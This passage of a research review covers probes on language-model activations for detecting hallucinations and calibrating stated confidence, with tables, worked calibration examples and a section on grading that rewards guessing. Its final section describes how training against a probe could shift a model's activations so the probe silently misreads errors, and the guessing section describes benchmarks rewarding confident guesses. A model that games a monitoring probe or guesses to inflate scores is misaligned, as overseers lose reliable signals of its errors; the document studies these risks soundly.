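| Observer probe | One pass through another model | Text only | Yes |

Linear probes on a model's own activations take the least compute to run because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. They suit developers and anyone who runs an open model, but outside users of commercial models usually cannot access the activations. Semantic entropy works through an ordinary text interface but takes several seconds per question. The observers also need only the text, and they took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on a data-centre chip. However, training them required thousands of human labels, and a new kind of response may require more.

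Developers already run probes in production to screen traffic for safety. Wang cites two such systems, one designed to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions. This suggests that cost isn't the main obstacle to using probes to detect hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues consider their own detector too unreliable for production because it misses more than a quarter of invented entities while flagging a tenth of genuine ones.

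## How are internal signals used to calibrate stated confidence?

People who use a chat model usually see its words, not its activations. If the model writes "90% sure" after answers that are right half the time, a better estimate inside the network doesn't help them. Researchers have tried to give users that estimate by displaying a probe's number or by changing the number the model states. A system can also use the probe's output, without displaying it, to determine when the model should decline to answer or look something up.

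### What a probe reads and what a model states

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared internal signals with stated confidence on the same answers. Two reasoning models answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, ten times per question, and ended each answer with a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe, a logistic regression trained on trivia, read the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

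| Questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The stated confidence scores were mostly far too high. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

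In other studies the gap was narrower. In the forecasting experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of the model's stated confidence was 0.093. Stated confidence ranked the forecasts by how likely they were to be right as well as the probe did, but its values were less accurate as probabilities. Kale tested five open models before they answered, and probes lowered ECE by 0.18 on factual questions and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics.

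Stated confidence also diverges from other internal measures. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities in 30 models and found only a weak association on average. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence and were less well calibrated.

Comparisons like the one in the table favour the probe, because it was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. A fairer test would use the same answers to calibrate the model's stated confidence too.

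### Turning a score into a probability

Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert any confidence score into a probability, using a set of answers whose correctness researchers already know. Platt scaling passes the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \sigma(as + b)$$

Researchers choose $a$ and $b$ to fit the marked answers as closely as possible, while temperature scaling fits only one number. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. It starts with the share of right answers at each score, and wherever a higher score has a lower share, it pools those neighbouring scores.

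Suppose a probe gives 40 answers one of four scores.

| Score | Right answers | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 5 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 8 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The best-fitting Platt scaling curve has $a$ = 5.93 and $b$ = −4.45. Answers scored 0.8 were right less often than those scored 0.7, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both 9/20, or 0.45. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs fewer examples, but it fits badly if the true relationship isn't S-shaped. Isotonic regression can follow any rising shape, including one produced by chance in a small sample. Like temperature scaling, neither adds information about which answers are wrong. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps the ranking of answers, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating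 ties.

When Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen's stated confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia fell from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. So on the kind of question used for fitting, correctness labels were enough to close the calibration gap without internal signals. But the same conversion left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets, where the probe averaged about 0.056. A conversion fitted where the model is right 73% of the time will overestimate accuracy where it is right 7% of the time, unless the score drops on the harder questions. The probe's score apparently dropped much further than the stated confidence did.

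### Showing the probe's number

The simplest use of a calibrated probe is to display its probability beside the answer, which requires no extra text from the model. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues built for forecasts was close to calibrated across the whole range, and it still outperformed stated confidence on questions from two other sources.

Xi and colleagues warn that users may trust a well-calibrated model more, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar kinds of questions could do more harm than the same errors from an obviously overconfident model.

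A displayed number would also have to work in the user's language, and collecting labelled errors in every language would be expensive. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French questions and tested it on translations into five other languages. The probe applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of the activations at all layers. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on open-ended factual questions. The probe reads either the end of the prompt ("before") or the last token of the answer ("after").

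| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

When applied after the answer, the French probe ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as probes trained on those languages, but it scored 0.23 lower than a Japanese probe on Japanese answers. The average probability of the answer's tokens needs no training. It ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as the French probe did, and Japanese answers far better (0.81).

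The probe's ECE is much lower than that of the model's stated confidence, which was 0.59 in Spanish and 0.72 in Japanese, in large part because the probe learned that the model is usually wrong. A baseline that ignored the answers and guessed "right" or "wrong" at random, in proportion to the model's accuracy, had an average ECE of 0.04. Kyriakou and colleagues also found that calibration transferred best between languages where the model was similarly accurate. One probe can therefore rank answers in several languages, but developers would probably need some labelled answers in each language to recalibrate it.

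### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered models to state a confidence close to a probe's estimate of their success rate. The probe used activations at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and they calibrated its output with isotonic regression. In a separate run, they asked the model only for its confidence and steered it while it replied. To choose the steering strength, they used earlier measurements of the average confidence that each strength produced on other problems. If the probe predicted 40%, they applied the strength that had produced an average stated confidence of 40%.

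On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are reductions by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper reports "4–7×". Each figure uses the average of 50 stated confidences per problem, so a user who asked once would get a noisier number. The probe had already produced a calibrated estimate before any steering, so the method uses a lot of extra computation to deliver it. The method is more valuable as evidence that researchers can control a model's stated confidence without changing its answers.

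Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain the right estimate but don't express it in their stated confidence. They found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). That is weak evidence by itself, since two perpendicular probes can still give similar scores. Ji, Yu and colleagues report a compatible result with a different method in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that it correlates only moderately with disagreement between the model's samples.

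*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes steering that is applied only when a probe predicts that a confident answer is wrong, so the model's confidence in its other answers does not change.

### Finetuning a model to state better numbers

Finetuning avoids having to read activations for every question. Xi and colleagues report that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state a confidence that matched its measured accuracy. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared probes with stated confidence and found that probes on an unchanged model generalised poorly. They trained a separate model to predict correctness instead.

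*ConfTuner* directly trains the confidence a model states, using a penalty based on the Brier score. If a model states confidence $p$ and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is $(p-y)^2$. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while always stating 1.0 gives 0.30. The average penalty is lowest at 0.7, so training favors stating the true chance of being right.

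Xi and colleagues used a probe's scores as training targets for stated confidence. For each training question, Qwen3-14B wrote 20 responses with reasoning and a stated confidence, and the probe scored each one. The researchers then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer unchanged. A second model rejected responses whose wording clashed with the new number. The researchers then finetuned the base version of Qwen on 10,000 of the edited responses.

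Finetuning reduced the model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the other three datasets. When the researchers finetuned on the same kind of responses but kept the original numbers, ECE on the other datasets was still 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers. The finetuned model's ECE on those datasets was still about twice that of the original probe.

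Training on the model's measured accuracy over 20 attempts at each question worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other datasets, even though measured accuracy was closer than the probe to the model's true success rate. To test why, Xi and colleagues rearranged the accuracy labels to match the probe's ranking of the responses. ECE fell to 0.145, most of the way to 0.113. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because the probe computes it from information in the activations. Measured accuracy also reflects things the activations don't contain, which the model can only memorise one question at a time.

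The probe-trained model's advantage over *ConfTuner* is less clear. On the other datasets, *ConfTuner* had a slightly worse ECE (0.125) but a better AUROC (0.815 against 0.783) and a better Brier score (0.136 against 0.147), although the researchers ran it only once. Its main drawback was that its final confidence often didn't match the one it gave during the reasoning. The two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of the responses that gave both, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained model.

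*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) also finetunes models towards a probe's reading. Before training, probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models, while the models' stated confidence averaged about 95–99%. Stated confidence varied too little to distinguish one answer from another, and rescaling it could not have fixed this.

A finetuned model also learns the errors of the probe it was trained to match. When Xi and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders, Qwen sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all four. The probe's average score on those answers was 0.67, and the finetuned models stayed confident too. When the probe ranked several answers to the same trivia question, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.65. Such training seems mainly to teach a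 model which questions it tends to get right, as Yax and colleagues also found on topics close to their training data.

Calibration also depends on which internal signal is used. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trains a model's stated confidence to match its token probabilities. This makes the two more consistent, but the stated confidence can still be badly calibrated if the token probabilities are.

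### Declining or searching

A system can also use a calibrated probability to decide whether to answer a question or decline. A rule for declining is usually judged by its coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With the isotonic probabilities in the earlier example, answering every question gives 100% coverage and 50% risk. Answering only when the probability is above 0.4 gives 75% coverage and a risk of 13/30, or 43%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gives 25% coverage and 20% risk.

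A developer can choose any point along this range by moving the threshold, whereas a model trained to say "I don't know" has one fixed coverage under a given prompt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore sets the threshold so that both approaches have the same coverage, then compares their risks. Otherwise, a model could look more accurate only because it declines more often.

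When a model has low confidence, searching for documents can be better than declining to answer, because the search may supply the missing fact. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search while they answer, lists three methods (CtrlA, UAR and SEAKR) that use a model's internal states to decide when to search. But low confidence isn't quite the right trigger, since a search helps only if the documents improve the answer.

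*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) directly predicts how much retrieved passages will improve a model's answer. Its method runs the model once on the question alone and once on the question with five retrieved passages, then makes the prediction from the two final activations. These two runs happen in parallel, whereas a comparable method has to generate both answers in full. The method therefore avoids generating the answers, but it still has to search for the passages first. It also finetunes the model with small adapters, so it isn't a plain probe.

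### Grading that rewards guessing

Training may give a model no incentive to use its estimate of its own accuracy, even when that estimate is good. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. In their account, hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors, because a model that can't tell some false statements from facts will produce some of them. Hallucinations then persist, they argue, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

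Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the model scores 700 by declining the questions it doesn't know and about 730 by guessing. Developers who select models by this score will prefer a model that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Choose a confidence threshold $t$, and give +1 for a right answer, $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect

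$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering at $p$ = 0.8 earns 0.2 points on average, and answering at $p$ = 0.6 loses 0.6. The model that guesses on 300 questions would gain 30 points and lose 810, for a total of −80, while the model that declines them keeps its 700. Ordinary grading is the case $t$ = 0, where any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile.

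Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place. This incentive also exists in training. Xi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning for reasoning models commonly rewards only correctness, so declining to answer scores no better than an error. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" and reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

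Changing the scoring rule rewards a model for using its confidence, but doesn't make that confidence accurate. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time, it will keep answering at $t$ = 0.75 and lose a point per question on average. The rule also tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, so good scores at one threshold don't show that the model is calibrated at others.

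### Whether training spoils the probe

Training a model on a probe's output could make the probe less reliable. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. A model rewarded for high scores from a correctness probe might become more accurate, or its activations might shift so that the probe gives wrong answers high scores.

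The risk depends on how researchers use the probe. Xi and colleagues use it to score the original model's responses once, then finetune the model to state those scores. This training doesn't reward the model for changing what a probe would read from its activations, but the activations still change, so the old probe may no longer fit. *HARISSA* (2026), a system that combines a model on a user's device with one on a server, addresses this by fitting its probes after finetuning, on the finetuned model's answers.

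The pressure is stronger when training pushes activations towards a particular probe output. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained models against probes that detect toxic text. New probes fitted after training recovered high accuracy, so the activations still contained information about toxicity. Using several different probes during training brought little practical benefit. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits its probes throughout training and reports that a new probe fitted afterwards had an AUROC comparable to that of a probe trained on the base model.

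These results are encouraging, but neither study trained on a correctness probe. Toxicity is visible in the text, so a model that still has to process toxic text benefits from continuing to represent it. The same may not be true of the model's own likely errors. Recovery also requires new labels, and a developer who keeps using the old probe gets no warning that it has failed. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe that does predict correctness, and updates it alongside the model. It also prevents the probe's training signal from altering the model's weights. This restriction blocks the most direct way of distorting the activations, although a model could still adapt indirectly if its reward depended on the probe's score.

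Finetuning a model to state a probe's score has another drawback, even if the probe still works afterwards. Before finetuning, a large gap between the probe's score and the model's stated confidence can be a sign that one of them is wrong. After finetuning, the two tend to share the same errors, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence. Checking either one then requires new answers labeled right or wrong.
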